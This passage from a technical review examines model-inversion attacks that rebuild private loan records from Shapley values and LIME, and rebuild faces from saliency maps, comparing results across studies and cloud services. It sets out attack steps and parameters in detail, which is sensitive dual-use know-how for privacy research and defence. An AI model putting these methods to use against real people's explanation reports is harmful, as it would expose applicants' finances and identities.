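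Other reviews report larger totals because they cover more topics. Allana and colleagues selected 57 studies from 1,943 published between 2019 and 2024 and included work on defences. Pachl and colleagues cover more than 70 publications up to March 2024, many of which are about falsifying explanations or using explanations to fool a model. They list only three inversion studies, all of which are among the four in the newer review.

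The 25 studies also cover some kinds of explanation much better than others. Counterfactual explanations appear in eight of them, and Shapley values and raw gradients in six each. There is little work on audio, other sequential data, text or language models.

### What cloud services return

A lender can rent explanation software from a cloud provider instead of writing its own. The provider then replies to the caller, which is the lender's program, and the lender decides how much of the reply the applicant sees.

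On Google's Vertex AI platform, an ordinary prediction request returns no explanation. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes a different request that returns the prediction with feature attributions. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for this request, it works only if the model has explanation settings. Models that Google's AutoML tool trains on tables need no special set-up. The caller can choose a different reference sample, or have the service average over more feature orders to reduce the error. Both options would help an attacker learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, if the attacker can send requests directly and not only through the lender's website.

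BigQuery, Google's database service, can explain predictions for whole tables of records. By default it lists only the five largest attributions for each record, as Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function* sets out. This hides less than one might expect, because the output also contains the prediction and the baseline value. Exact attributions add up to the difference between the two, so the reader can work out the missing total:

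$$\text{sum of unlisted attributions} = \text{prediction} - \text{baseline} - \text{sum of the five listed}$$

If the model has six features, this sum is the sixth attribution. If it has more, the reader learns only the total of the missing attributions. The function also copies to its output any columns that the model doesn't use. If one of these columns contains names or account numbers, the output shows whom each explanation describes.

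The equivalent from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is SageMaker Clarify. Once a developer has attached an explainer to a model, the service explains every record by default. In AWS's *Code examples*, a program submits a record with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reply contains one prediction and four attributions, but not the four values. The developer can limit explanations to certain records, such as those with a predicted probability above 0.5, using a setting described in AWS's *The EnableExplanations expression*. However, a caller can send a different setting with a request, and the caller's setting takes precedence, according to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*. A developer therefore can't rely on this setting to withhold explanations from people who can call the service directly.

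Microsoft presents explanations mainly as a tool for developers, who view them in a dashboard while debugging or auditing a model. In an older version of its software kit, described in *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)*, a deployed model returns feature importance only if the developer installs an explainer alongside it. The guide's sample program returns predictions and importance values but not the inputs.

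So some replies for tables do contain scores without the input values, as the attacks on Shapley values assume. For text and images, the documented formats often include the input itself, which leaves nothing to reconstruct. Given the sentence "This is a good product", Amazon's text explainer returns each word and its position next to its score. Google displays image attributions as an overlay on the original photograph, and Microsoft draws text attributions as a heatmap over the original document. Some table reports also include the input values. Luo and colleagues give the demonstrations for IBM's explanation toolkit and the SHAP library as examples, whereas Google's demonstration showed only the Shapley values.

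Reconstruction matters when the scores are kept separately from the data. Clarify's batch jobs, for example, save the SHAP values of individual records in a separate file. In *Clarify availability change*, AWS suggests that companies keep such files if they need them for audits and delete them otherwise. A company that guards its loan applications closely might be less careful with a file that seems to contain only scores.

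Google and Amazon are winding down these products. Google Cloud stopped developing Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. Both companies recommend the free SHAP library as a replacement, and Google also suggests LIME. Lenders that switch can still compute the same kinds of scores, but they will have to decide for themselves what a report contains and who can read it. Luo and colleagues' 2022 results on Google's platform will soon describe a discontinued service, but the relationship between inputs and Shapley values doesn't depend on who computes the values.

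Luo and colleagues ran their attack on commercial platforms, but their targets were rows in existing datasets, not a lender's customers. Their experiments test whether an attacker who has an explanation can reconstruct the record behind it, but not how easily the attacker could get that explanation.

### Why companies release explanations

Companies have practical reasons to produce explanations. Microsoft recommends them for finding out why a model made a mistake, checking whether it relies on sensitive features, building users' trust, and supporting regulatory audits. One of its examples is a customer who wants to know why their loan application failed.

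European law is another reason. According to Pachl and colleagues, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) encourages organisations to give understandable reasons for automated decisions that involve personal data, and the EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. As described, neither law calls for a number for each feature. A lender could give an understandable reason by telling the applicant that their debts were too high for their income. Anyone who saw that reason would learn something about the applicant, but much less than from a precise Shapley value for each entry on the form.

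Numerical attributions may not be the best way to inform applicants. Allana and colleagues cite evidence that end users find feature-based explanations hard to understand, although researchers find them useful. Developers need the numbers to investigate errors, but they often have the input records too, so a leak from their systems could expose the records directly.

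## Recovering table records from Shapley values

If a model is linear, an attacker can recover the input by dividing each Shapley value by its feature's weight. Most deployed models are not linear, and outsiders rarely know their formulas. Luo and colleagues designed two attacks for this harder case, one that uses auxiliary data and one that needs none. Neither attack requires knowing the reference sample, as long as the service uses the same one for the attacker's queries and the victim's.

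### The attack with auxiliary data

In the loan example, the first attacker might be a rival bank whose own customers fill in similar forms. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends every auxiliary record to the service and stores the Shapley values that come back.
2. The attacker trains a neural network on these pairs. This attack model, $\psi$, takes a set of Shapley values as its input and produces a full record as its output.
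3. The attacker feeds the victim's Shapley values into the trained network. Its output is the reconstruction.

Training means choosing $\psi$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X_{aux}|} \sum_{x \in X_{aux}} L\big(\psi(s(x)),\, x\big) + \Omega(\psi)$$

where $X_{aux}$ is the auxiliary data, $s(x)$ is the set of Shapley values for record $x$, and $L$ measures how far the reconstruction is from the real record. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises overly complicated networks. Without it, the network might fit the random sampling errors in the Shapley values instead of their relationship to the inputs.

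The attack model is small. For census records with 14 features, it has one hidden layer of 56 units and 14 outputs, each between 0 and 1.

The network takes all the Shapley values as input together, so it can partly account for interactions between features. But no network can distinguish records with identical Shapley values, such as (2, 6) and (3, 4) in the product model $x_1 x_2$. It will output a compromise between them, or something closer to whichever record is more common in the auxiliary data. A reconstruction therefore combines information from the Shapley values with what the attacker already knew about typical records.

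### The attack without auxiliary data

The second attacker only needs to know which values each feature can take. Luo and colleagues first consider a simple attack that generates random records until one has nearly the same full set of Shapley values as the victim's record. This could take more than 10,000 queries, and the matching record might still be very different from the victim's.

They instead treat the features one at a time, by assuming that the target model is roughly a sum of separate curves, one per feature:

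$$f(x) \approx f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Statisticians call this a generalised additive model. Each Shapley value then depends only on that feature's own curve, apart from sampling error, and the attacker never has to work out the curves. It is enough that two records with similar Shapley values for income probably have similar incomes. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker invents a set of records, choosing each feature at random and independently of the others, and collects their Shapley values.
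2. For feature $i$, the attacker sorts the invented records by how close their Shapley value is to the victim's.
3. The 30 closest records become candidates, along with any others within a set distance. Luo and colleagues set this distance to a fifth of the range of the available Shapley values.
4. If the candidates' values for feature $i$ spread over more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker gives no answer for that feature.
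5. Otherwise the attacker's estimate is the average of the candidates' values.

Suppose the victim's Shapley value for income is 0.30. Three invented applicants have values of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.32, and their incomes are 54,000, 55,500 and 56,000. The attacker averages these incomes and gets about 55,200, close to the true income of 55,000. If age barely affects the score, the invented applicants with the closest Shapley values for age might be 22, 47 and 71. Those ages are too far apart to average, so the attacker gives up on age. The attacker also gives up if the lender considers both very young and very old applicants risky, since two distant ages then have the same Shapley value.

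Luo and colleagues derive a bound on the error. Let $k$ be the number of candidates, $a$ and $b$ their lowest and highest values, and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. For any $u > 1$ and $w > 0$, with $\hat{x}_i$ as the estimate,

$$\Pr\big(|x_i - \hat{x}_i| \le u\sigma + w\big) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{u^2} - 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{u^2}\right) \exp\left(-\frac{2w^2 k}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

The first part comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of $k$ draws falls far from the true mean.

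The paper's example uses $u = 2$, $w = 0.1$ and $k = 30$. If the candidates span 0.1, $\sigma$ is at most 0.05, and the error is below $2 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2$ with a probability of about 75%. If they span 0.5, the error is below 0.6 with a probability of 61%.

This guarantee is weak in practice. The attacker accepts candidates that span up to 0.4, for which the same calculation gives an error of at most 0.5 with a probability of about 71%. Always guessing 0.5 would never give an error larger than 0.5. The bound also treats the victim's value as another draw from the pool of candidates, even though the candidates come from invented records and the victim is a real person. The evidence for the attack therefore comes mainly from experiments.

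### The experiments

Luo and colleagues used six public datasets. They cover census records (the Adult dataset), bank marketing, credit-card clients, diabetes patients, truck faults and insurance customers, with 30,000 to 90,000 records each. On these they trained four types of target model:

- neural networks with two hidden layers
- support-vector machines (SVMs) of a kind that can draw curved boundaries between classes
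- random forests, which combine 100 separately trained decision trees
- gradient-boosted trees, in which each of 100 trees corrects the errors of the earlier ones

They deployed models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and ran IBM's explanation package on their own machine. For comparison, they wrote a plain version of the sampling method. They repeated each experiment with ten different reference samples and averaged the results.

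They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measured the mean absolute error (MAE) over $m$ victims and $n$ features:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \hat{x}_i^j - x_i^j \right|$$

An MAE of 0.1 means that the attacker's estimates are off by a tenth of a feature's range on average. This error matters more for some features than for others. If the highest income in the data is a million and most people earn under 100,000, an income estimate that is off by 0.1 is useless. Oksuz and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that an average over all features can hide the exact recovery of a particularly sensitive one.

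For the second attack, Luo and colleagues also report a success rate:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\text{number of feature values for which the attacker gives an answer}}{mn}$$

The name "success rate" is misleading because any answer counts as a success, however wrong. The rate has to be read together with the error, which covers only the features for which the attacker gave an answer.

### What the attacks recovered

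With 100 queries, the first attack was off by about 10% of a feature's range on average. Luo and colleagues say that the second recovered at least 30% of features with an error of about 14%, but their detailed results include two cases slightly below 30%, both with tree-based models.

They compared the first attack with random guesses drawn from the auxiliary data, and the second with random numbers from a uniform distribution or a bell curve centred on 0.5. Both attacks did much better than these baselines, but an attacker could easily improve on random guessing. Always guessing a feature's median has a smaller expected error than drawing a random value, by up to half, except in special cases where the two are equal. For the neural network trained on census records, random guessing had an error of 0.193, so median guessing would have had an error of at least 0.097. The first attack's error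 was lower still, at 0.077. However, none of these comparisons measures added leakage.

More queries helped the first attack only a little, but they let the second attack answer many more features. On the credit-card network, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 lowered the first attack's error by 0.03 and the second's by 0.05. With 100 invented records and a minimum of 30 candidates, the second attack must average nearly a third of all the invented values, and these are often too spread out to give an answer. The table gives the percentage of features answered with 100 queries and with 1,600.

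| Dataset | Neural network | SVM | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 59 → 80 | 56 → 96 | 45 → 59 | 47 → 75 |
| Diabetes | 39 → 83 | 38 → 70 | 28 → 45 | 32 → 54 |
| Truck faults | 78 → 99.7 | 90 → 96 | 31 → 49 | 29 → 38 |
| Insurance | 95 → 97 | 61 → 75 | 32 → 45 | 30 → 34 |

Luo and colleagues rank neural networks as the most vulnerable, followed by SVMs, random forests and boosted trees. They attribute this to how each model's output changes with an important feature. A neural network's output tends to change smoothly, often almost in a straight line, while the output of a collection of trees changes in many small jumps. That would hinder both attacks, since the first has to learn the jumps and the second relies on similar Shapley values coming from similar inputs. The ranking is approximate, because the second attack gave estimates for more features with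 boosted trees than with random forests on two of the four datasets, and sometimes for more with SVMs than with neural networks.

Luo and colleagues also found that the second attack generally estimated fewer features with Microsoft's and IBM's explanation tools than with Google's. For boosted trees trained on the bank data, it estimated 34% of features with either Microsoft's or IBM's tool and 60% with Google's. The pattern was reversed for the neural network trained on diabetes records.

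Sampling error in the Shapley values offered little protection. In a test on boosted trees, Luo and colleagues lowered the permitted error from a fifth of the range of Shapley values to zero. On the credit-card data, the share of features for which the attack returned a value rose only from 46.9% to 48.2%. Sampling about 37 random orders of the features is enough to reach the largest of these error levels, so a service that samples to save computation does not protect its customers by doing so.

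### Which features are easiest to recover

The attacks recovered important features best. Luo and colleagues measured importance by how strongly a feature correlates with the model's outputs. Among the first twelve features of the credit-card data, seven had correlations of about 0.5 or more, and the first attack's errors on them were 0.05 to 0.08. The other five had correlations below 0.1 and errors of 0.11 to 0.28.

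The pattern is much weaker for diabetes patients. The most important of the first twelve features had a correlation of 0.60 and an error of 0.124, while one with a correlation of 0.03 had an error of 0.126. These errors are hard to compare across features, because a feature that hardly varies is easy to guess whether or not it affects the model's output.

An unimportant feature can also be recovered from related features. In one synthetic dataset, nine of the twelve features were either key features or linear combinations of them. One of the nine had a correlation of only 0.12 with the outputs, but the first attack recovered it with an error of 0.04, about as well as the strongest features. The attack model could probably infer this feature from the key features combined to make it. The second attack cannot do this because it processes each feature separately.

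### The withdrawn theorem

In 2024 Luo and colleagues withdrew the theorem that had motivated the first attack. They now rely on the observation that no two records in their experiments had the same set of Shapley values. They say that if two records did, the attacker could drop both before training.

The observation is weaker support than it may seem. Any finite list of records is likely to produce distinct sets of numbers when each set has 14 or more decimals. Sampling error alone can make the sets distinct, even for records whose exact Shapley values are equal. Distinct values are also not enough for the attack to work. A scrambling function could give every record a unique code and still defeat the attack model, because similar codes would belong to unrelated records. The model can reconstruct a record outside its training data only if similar Shapley values come from similar inputs.

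The experiments are the best evidence that Shapley values often reveal the records behind them. Luo and colleagues tested the first attack on records that they had used to train neither the target model nor the attack model. Those results do not depend on the theorem, and neither does the second attack, which has its own error bound. But without the theorem, they have no general reason to expect the first attack to work on a new model or dataset, so someone who wants to know whether a particular lender's reports are vulnerable has to test them.

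### Toma and Kikuchi's experiments

Toma and Kikuchi, of Meiji University, programmed both attacks themselves. Their October 2023 paper tested the attacks on the census data against a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. It confirmed the main finding for the first attack. The attack's error fell as the auxiliary data grew from 100 to 1,600 records, and was lower than that of random guessing for every model.

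Toma and Kikuchi had less favourable results for the second attack. It beat random guessing, but neither its error nor its success rate improved with more queries. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, extra queries had clearly increased the share of features for which the attack gave an answer.

The two groups define success differently, so their success rates are not comparable. Toma and Kikuchi count a guess at a category as a success only if it is correct, and an estimate of a number only if its error is within a threshold, which they do not state. Their definition is closer to what most readers would expect "success" to mean.

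They also found no support for the claim that neural networks are the most vulnerable to the first attack. The attack had the lowest error on boosted trees when it used 100 auxiliary records, and on the random forest when it used more. In their slides for the paper, they conclude that none of the three models was clearly riskier than the others. The paper's conclusion names SVMs as the most vulnerable, although its experiments did not include any.

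The finding on important features was better supported. With the first attack, most features whose association with the outcome was above 0.3 had errors below 0.1. Errors for weakly associated features varied widely, and weekly working hours had the largest. The second attack showed no such pattern.

Differences in how the groups prepared the data may explain some of the disagreement. Toma and Kikuchi gave every category its own yes-or-no column, so marital status, for example, became several columns, and 14 features became 119. The attack model can then produce a record that is 0.4 married and 0.3 divorced, which matches no real person. Toma and Kikuchi acknowledge that this encoding distorts their estimate of the risk. Luo and colleagues list 14 features for the same data, so they apparently turned each category into a single number. This also has a drawback, because the distance between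 the numbers for two countries is arbitrary.

### The choice of attack model

Toma and Kikuchi proved that the attack is exact for linear models and tested this on the census data. With 1,600 auxiliary records, a linear attack model recovered all 14 features of every victim.

A small example in the same paper shows how much the attacker's choice of method matters. The researchers generated ten records with four features, fitted target models to five of the records and attacked the other five. The table gives the average error.

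| Target model | Linear attack model | Decision tree as attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The features have a standard deviation of about 1, so an average error of 1.00 is very poor. One attack model can recover everything from the same Shapley values that are almost useless to another. The exact figures mean little with so few records, but the first row shows that an attack may fail because of a bad choice of attack model.

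The training procedure also affected the attack's accuracy on the census data. Toma and Kikuchi trained the same attack network with four standard optimisers, which are rules for adjusting a network's parameters. The attack was least accurate with plain stochastic gradient descent and most accurate with RMSprop, which adapts its step size during training. A published error therefore shows what one attacker achieved, and another might recover more from the same explanations.

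### The disagreement over LIME

Luo and colleagues also tried their first attack on LIME and DeepLIFT, a method that compares a neural network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. The target was a neural network trained on the census data and deployed on Google's platform.

| Explanation | MAE |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.077 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.153 |
| LIME | 0.188 |
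| Random guessing | 0.193 |

They argue that a Shapley value always comes from the same fixed calculation, whereas LIME and DeepLIFT use rules of thumb that relate inputs to explanations differently from one record to the next. With those two methods, the attack model has no stable relationship to learn. Their second attack relies on the Shapley formula, so it does not apply to LIME or DeepLIFT.

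By contrast, Toma and Kikuchi's technical report *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics LIME and Shapley Values* (2024) found that the first attack beat random guessing on LIME as well as Shapley values, for every type of target model. More auxiliary data made the attack more accurate on both.

| | Luo and colleagues | Toma and Kikuchi |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Census | Census, bank marketing, credit card |
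| Target models | Neural network | Neural network, random forest, boosted trees, SVM, linear regression |
| Measures | MAE | MAE and share of features recovered correctly |
| Result on LIME | Barely better than guessing | Better than guessing |

The attack models had the same structure, with four hidden units per feature, so structure does not explain the disagreement, but training might. A network that learned nothing from LIME could still learn a typical value for each feature, which would usually beat random guessing by a clear margin. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing the middle has an error of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for random guesses. An error of 0.188 against 0.193 suggests that the network did not learn even the typical values. Luo and colleagues say the training hardly converged. Their pseudocode uses plain gradient steps, similar to the optimiser that did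 worst in Toma and Kikuchi's tests, although the same procedure worked on Shapley values.

For the same reason, beating random guessing is weak evidence that LIME leaks anything. Toma's thesis summary, *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, provides better evidence. It covers the same three datasets and all the target models except linear regression. The share of features the attack recovered correctly from LIME rose from 62% with 100 auxiliary records to 83% with 1,600. For Shapley values, it rose from 65% to 77%. An attack model that ignored the explanations would probably not have improved so much with extra data, or overtaken the attack on Shapley values. The attack on LIME did worse than random guessing in one case, which combined boosted trees, the census data and 100 auxiliary records.

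In the technical report, Shapley values leaked more than LIME on average for every amount of auxiliary data, but in the thesis summary, LIME leaked more once the attacker had 1,600 records. The linear target model, which appears only in the report, could account for the difference. Shapley values reveal a linear model's inputs exactly, while a good LIME explanation approximates the model's weights, which contain nothing about the record. Including that model would raise the average leakage for Shapley values and lower it for LIME.

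LIME's settings may matter even more. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of model extraction, explains that LIME sorts continuous features into bins and attaches each coefficient to a feature and a bin. An applicant's report might contain the line "age between 37 and 48: +0.12". Anyone who reads it learns the applicant's approximate age without any attack. If the lender removes the labels and keeps only the coefficients, the attacker has to infer the bin. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Toma and Kikuchi say whether their version of LIME used bins.

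On balance, the evidence favours Toma and Kikuchi on whether an attacker can learn something about the input from LIME coefficients. It does not establish whether LIME is safer than Shapley values. Testing that would require attacking both explanations of the same models, with a well-trained attack model for each and the LIME settings stated.

### Work since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either attack on Shapley values, and the review by Oksuz and colleagues includes none. Toma and Kikuchi's LIME results come from a student's thesis summary and a technical report that was not peer-reviewed.

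*Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) is the closest recent work, though its aim is different. It describes five attacks on the SHAP values of a model that forecasts household energy use from the consumption of individual appliances. In one, the attacker measures how evenly an explanation's weight is spread across the appliances. If a few appliances dominate, such as the kettle and the oven's extractor fan, the attacker takes this as a sign that the household's profile was in the training data. This membership inference could reveal something about the household's routines, but it does not reconstruct the meter readings.

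## Recovering images from saliency maps

An attacker gains little by inferring each pixel of a photograph separately, because there are thousands of them and no single one matters much. But a saliency map has the same layout as the photograph, and an attack model can exploit that. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with faces. Its main example is a service that reads emotion from a face, for instance to monitor pupils' engagement in class or detect drowsy drivers. For each photograph, the service returns confidence scores for six emotions and a saliency map, which the person might need in order to dispute the result. The attacker obtains a stranger's scores and map, perhaps through a data breach, and tries to rebuild the face and identify the person.

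### How the attack model builds a face

The attacker sends their own photographs to the service and trains a network to reconstruct them from the predictions and saliency maps the service returns. The attacker then gives the network the victim's prediction and map. The first attack on Shapley values uses the same method, but the network here has to produce an image.

The simplest version uses only the six scores, not the map. It feeds them to a transposed convolutional network, which works roughly like an image-recognition network in reverse. An image-recognition network slides small filters over a picture and repeatedly merges neighbouring values into a short list of numbers. The transposed network starts with a short list and spreads each value over a small patch, using patterns it learned in training. For faces of 128 by 128 pixels, it turns the scores into a grid of 4 by 4 cells, then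 doubles the grid's width and height five times. Each cell of the smallest grid holds 1,024 numbers, while each cell of the largest holds only the brightness of one pixel.

This prediction-only attack is older than the work on explanations. According to *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey of model inversion, it began with services that reveal only some of their confidence scores. The attacker truncates the scores for their own photographs in the same way, so that the network trains on the kind of data it will later receive.

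Zhao and colleagues tried four ways of adding the map:

- **Flatten.** The attacker writes out the map's values as one long list and joins it to the scores. A 16 by 16 map adds 256 numbers, but the list doesn't show which values were neighbours.
- **CNN.** An ordinary convolutional network first condenses the map into 64 numbers that describe its patterns.
- **U-Net.** A similar network condenses the map, but shortcut connections also copy its intermediate grids to the stages of the expanding network that have the same size. The position of a bright edge can then reach the output without passing through the 64 numbers.
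- **Flatten and U-Net combined.** The expanding network receives the scores, the 64 numbers, the full list of map values and the shortcuts.

The shortcuts carry more detail when the saliency map is larger. A gradient map is as large as the photograph, so the network has shortcuts at every size up to 128 by 128. With a 16 by 16 map, the shortcuts stop at that size, and the network has to fill in finer detail from what it has learned about faces in general.

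The attacker trains the network $\psi$ to minimise the squared difference between rebuilt and real photographs. With the map as a second input, the loss is

$$L_r = \sum_{x \in X_{aux}} \big\| \psi(f(x), e(x)) - x \big\|^2$$

where $X_{aux}$ is the attacker's set of photographs, $f(x)$ the prediction and $e(x)$ the map. This loss explains why the prediction-only attack does badly. When many photographs lead to the same outputs, the single guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average. Many people smile in a way that produces nearly the same six scores, so the network draws an average smiling face for all of them. The prediction-only faces that Zhao and colleagues show are indeed poor and look alike. A map helps by reducing the number of photographs that fit.

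### What each kind of map contains

Write $y^c$ for the model's score for class $c$, such as "happy", and $x_{ij}$ for the brightness of one pixel. Two of the maps that Zhao and colleagues tested are

$$\text{gradient}_{ij} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \text{gradient times input}_{ij} = x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and its formula doesn't include the pixel's brightness. In a linear model, the gradient therefore contains no information about the photograph. In a neural network, it contains some indirectly, because the photograph determines which hidden units are active, and only active units contribute to the gradient. The first layer of the emotion model applies 128 filters at each of 128 by 128 positions, which makes about two million units. Their on-off pattern can reveal a lot about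 a face, although the attacker sees only the pattern's combined effect on the gradient.

A gradient-times-input map is the photograph multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the gradient. Where the gradient changes little from one pixel to the next, the map reproduces the local shading of the face. A black pixel has zero brightness, so its value in the map is always zero.

Grad-CAM uses the activation maps $A^k$ of the network's last convolutional layer. Each one records how strongly filter $k$ responded in each part of the photograph. Grad-CAM adds them up with weights:

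$$E^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big) \qquad\qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient of the score over the $H \times W$ cells of map $k$, and ReLU replaces negative values in the weighted sum of the maps with zero. The activation maps are a transformed version of the photograph, so Grad-CAM contains information about both the image and the score's sensitivity. But summing hundreds of maps into one hides much of what each filter detected.

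The fourth method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the model's score back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, keeping the total the same, and the pixels' final shares form the map. Zhao and colleagues group LRP with the gradient as a method that shows only sensitivity, and whether they are right affects the ranking.

### The experiments

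Zhao and colleagues used three main datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | What the target model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCV-MEFED, posed facial expressions of 115 people | 24,120 | 128 × 128 | Emotion, or in a second test identity |
| CelebA, photographs of 1,000 celebrities | 30,000 | 256 × 256 | Identity |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 70,000 | 32 × 32 | Digit |

The target model was trained on half of each dataset, and the attacker was given the other half. The attacker used 80% of that half to train the attack model, and the remaining 20% served as the victims. No victim's photograph was in the target model's training data, so the attack recovers query records.

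Zhao and colleagues chose target models with only two to four convolutional layers so that the Grad-CAM maps would not shrink below 16 by 16. This choice helps the attacker. ResNet-50, a common deeper network, produces maps of only 7 by 7 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

### How to judge a rebuilt face

Squared pixel error is a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches $a$ and $b$ from the same place in the two pictures:

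$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the patches. The constants are about 6.5 and 58.5 when brightness runs from 0 to 255, and they prevent division by numbers near zero. The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares patterns. Identical patches score 1, and the score for a whole picture is the average over its patches.

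Suppose the brightness of a patch of skin and eyebrow has a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker reconstructs it as plain grey with the correct average brightness. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is only 0.006, which is almost perfect, but the SSIM is $58.5 / (400 + 58.5)$, or about 0.13.

SSIM doesn't measure whether the person in a rebuilt photograph is recognisable. To measure that, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network to name the people in the original photographs, then gave it the rebuilt ones. The share it named correctly is the re-identification accuracy. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure, because a high SSIM may come mostly from the background, while a visibly flawed face can still identify the person.

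### What the attack recovered

Every way of adding the saliency map beat the prediction-only attack. Flatten helped least, then CNN, then U-Net, and Flatten and U-Net combined helped most. The map was the same each time, so these differences came from the attack model's design, and an attacker with a weak design would have underestimated how much the map leaks.

The kind of map mattered too. On the emotion task, the attack did worst with predictions alone and then improved in this order:

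1. LRP
2. gradient
3. Grad-CAM
4. gradient times input

The formulas suggest this order, except for LRP. Grad-CAM beat the gradient even though its map has 256 values and the gradient's has 16,384.

Grad-CAM can produce a map for each possible class, so a service might show why the model chose "happy" and also why it didn't choose "sad". Six such maps of one photograph helped the attacker more than a single map did, and the separate activation maps that Grad-CAM combines helped even more. The emotion model has 512 of these activation maps, with 131,072 values in total, eight times the number of pixels in the photograph. Zhao and colleagues think that developers would use the activation maps for debugging and are unlikely to show them to users, but a service that doesn't restrict access could expose them anyway.

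Zhao and colleagues report their main results as multiples of the prediction-only attack's re-identification accuracy. On the emotion task, accuracy rose by up to 33 times with one map, 39 times with a map for each emotion and 42 times with the separate activation maps. On CelebA it rose by up to 2.4 times. The paper shows the accuracies themselves only in charts. No accuracy can exceed 100%, so a 42-fold gain means that the prediction-only attack identified at most 2.4% of people on the emotion task. Guessing at random among 115 people would be right 0.9% of the time. If the prediction-only attack did at least that well, the 33-fold gain corresponds to an accuracy between roughly 30% and 79%. Even 30% is a serious leak, but the multiple is so large mainly because emotion scores reveal almost nothing about identity.

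The CelebA multiple is smaller for a related reason. The target model there identifies the person, so its 1,000 confidence scores already contain information about identity. When the model is right, an attacker who knows what the scores stand for can get the name from them without reconstructing the image. The map mainly exposes how the person looked in that photograph, such as whether they wore glasses or a hat.

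The attack's success may depend partly on the map. It worked better when the map concentrated on the face rather than the blank area around it, and worse when the map was unusual for its class. The target model's accuracy made no difference, although *The Secret Revealer* had found that more accurate models leak more. Zhao and colleagues explain that the earlier attack reconstructs a typical training image for a class, which an accurate model has learned well, whereas theirs reconstructs a particular query.

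### A second test of the ranking

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations*, repeated the attack to test a defence that adds learned noise to the maps. Their results without the defence are useful because they include the actual figures. They used similar target models, ran each attack five times, and added two datasets of everyday objects and animals, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet-100 (100 classes and larger pictures). Each cell of the table gives the share of rebuilt pictures that a separate network classified correctly, followed by the SSIM.

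| Dataset | Prediction only | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.2%, 0.44 | 10.0%, 0.65 | 11.0%, 0.58 | 21.5%, 0.82 |
| ImageNet-100 | 3.7%, 0.34 | 12.4%, 0.39 | 6.2%, 0.35 | 26.9%, 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.7%, 0.17 | 37.7%, 0.29 | 39.5%, 0.33 | 66.5%, 0.89 |
| MNIST | 97.5%, 0.55 | 98.5%, 0.91 | 98.7%, 0.96 | 98.7%, 0.98 |

The maps again helped in every case. The MNIST row shows why one measure is not enough. The prediction already reveals which digit someone wrote, so a network can recognise nearly all the rebuilt digits with or without a map. But with the map, SSIM rises from 0.55 to more than 0.9, which means the map exposes the shape of the individual's handwriting.

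The accuracies on CelebA are low, but they may understate the danger. The network used to identify the rebuilt faces was as shallow as the target model and was trained on the same data, about 15 photographs per person, so it may well have misidentified many of the original photographs too. Neither group asked people to identify the rebuilt faces, although Fredrikson and colleagues had run such a test in 2015.

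Jeong and colleagues later found a different ranking of the maps than Zhao and colleagues did. LRP revealed the least in Zhao's tests, but in Jeong's it had the highest SSIM on all four datasets and roughly twice the accuracy of the other maps on faces. Grad-CAM and the gradient also swapped places on ImageNet-100. Jeong and colleagues did not test gradient times input.

The formula for LRP offers a likely explanation. In its simplest version, unit $i$ receives the relevance

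$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_m a_m w_{mj}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has already received. In the lowest layer, $a_i$ is the brightness of a pixel. The photograph is therefore a factor in the map, as it is in gradient times input. In a network of ordinary ReLU units without constant terms, the two maps are in fact identical under this rule. On that reading LRP belongs at the top of the ranking, where Jeong and colleagues found it.

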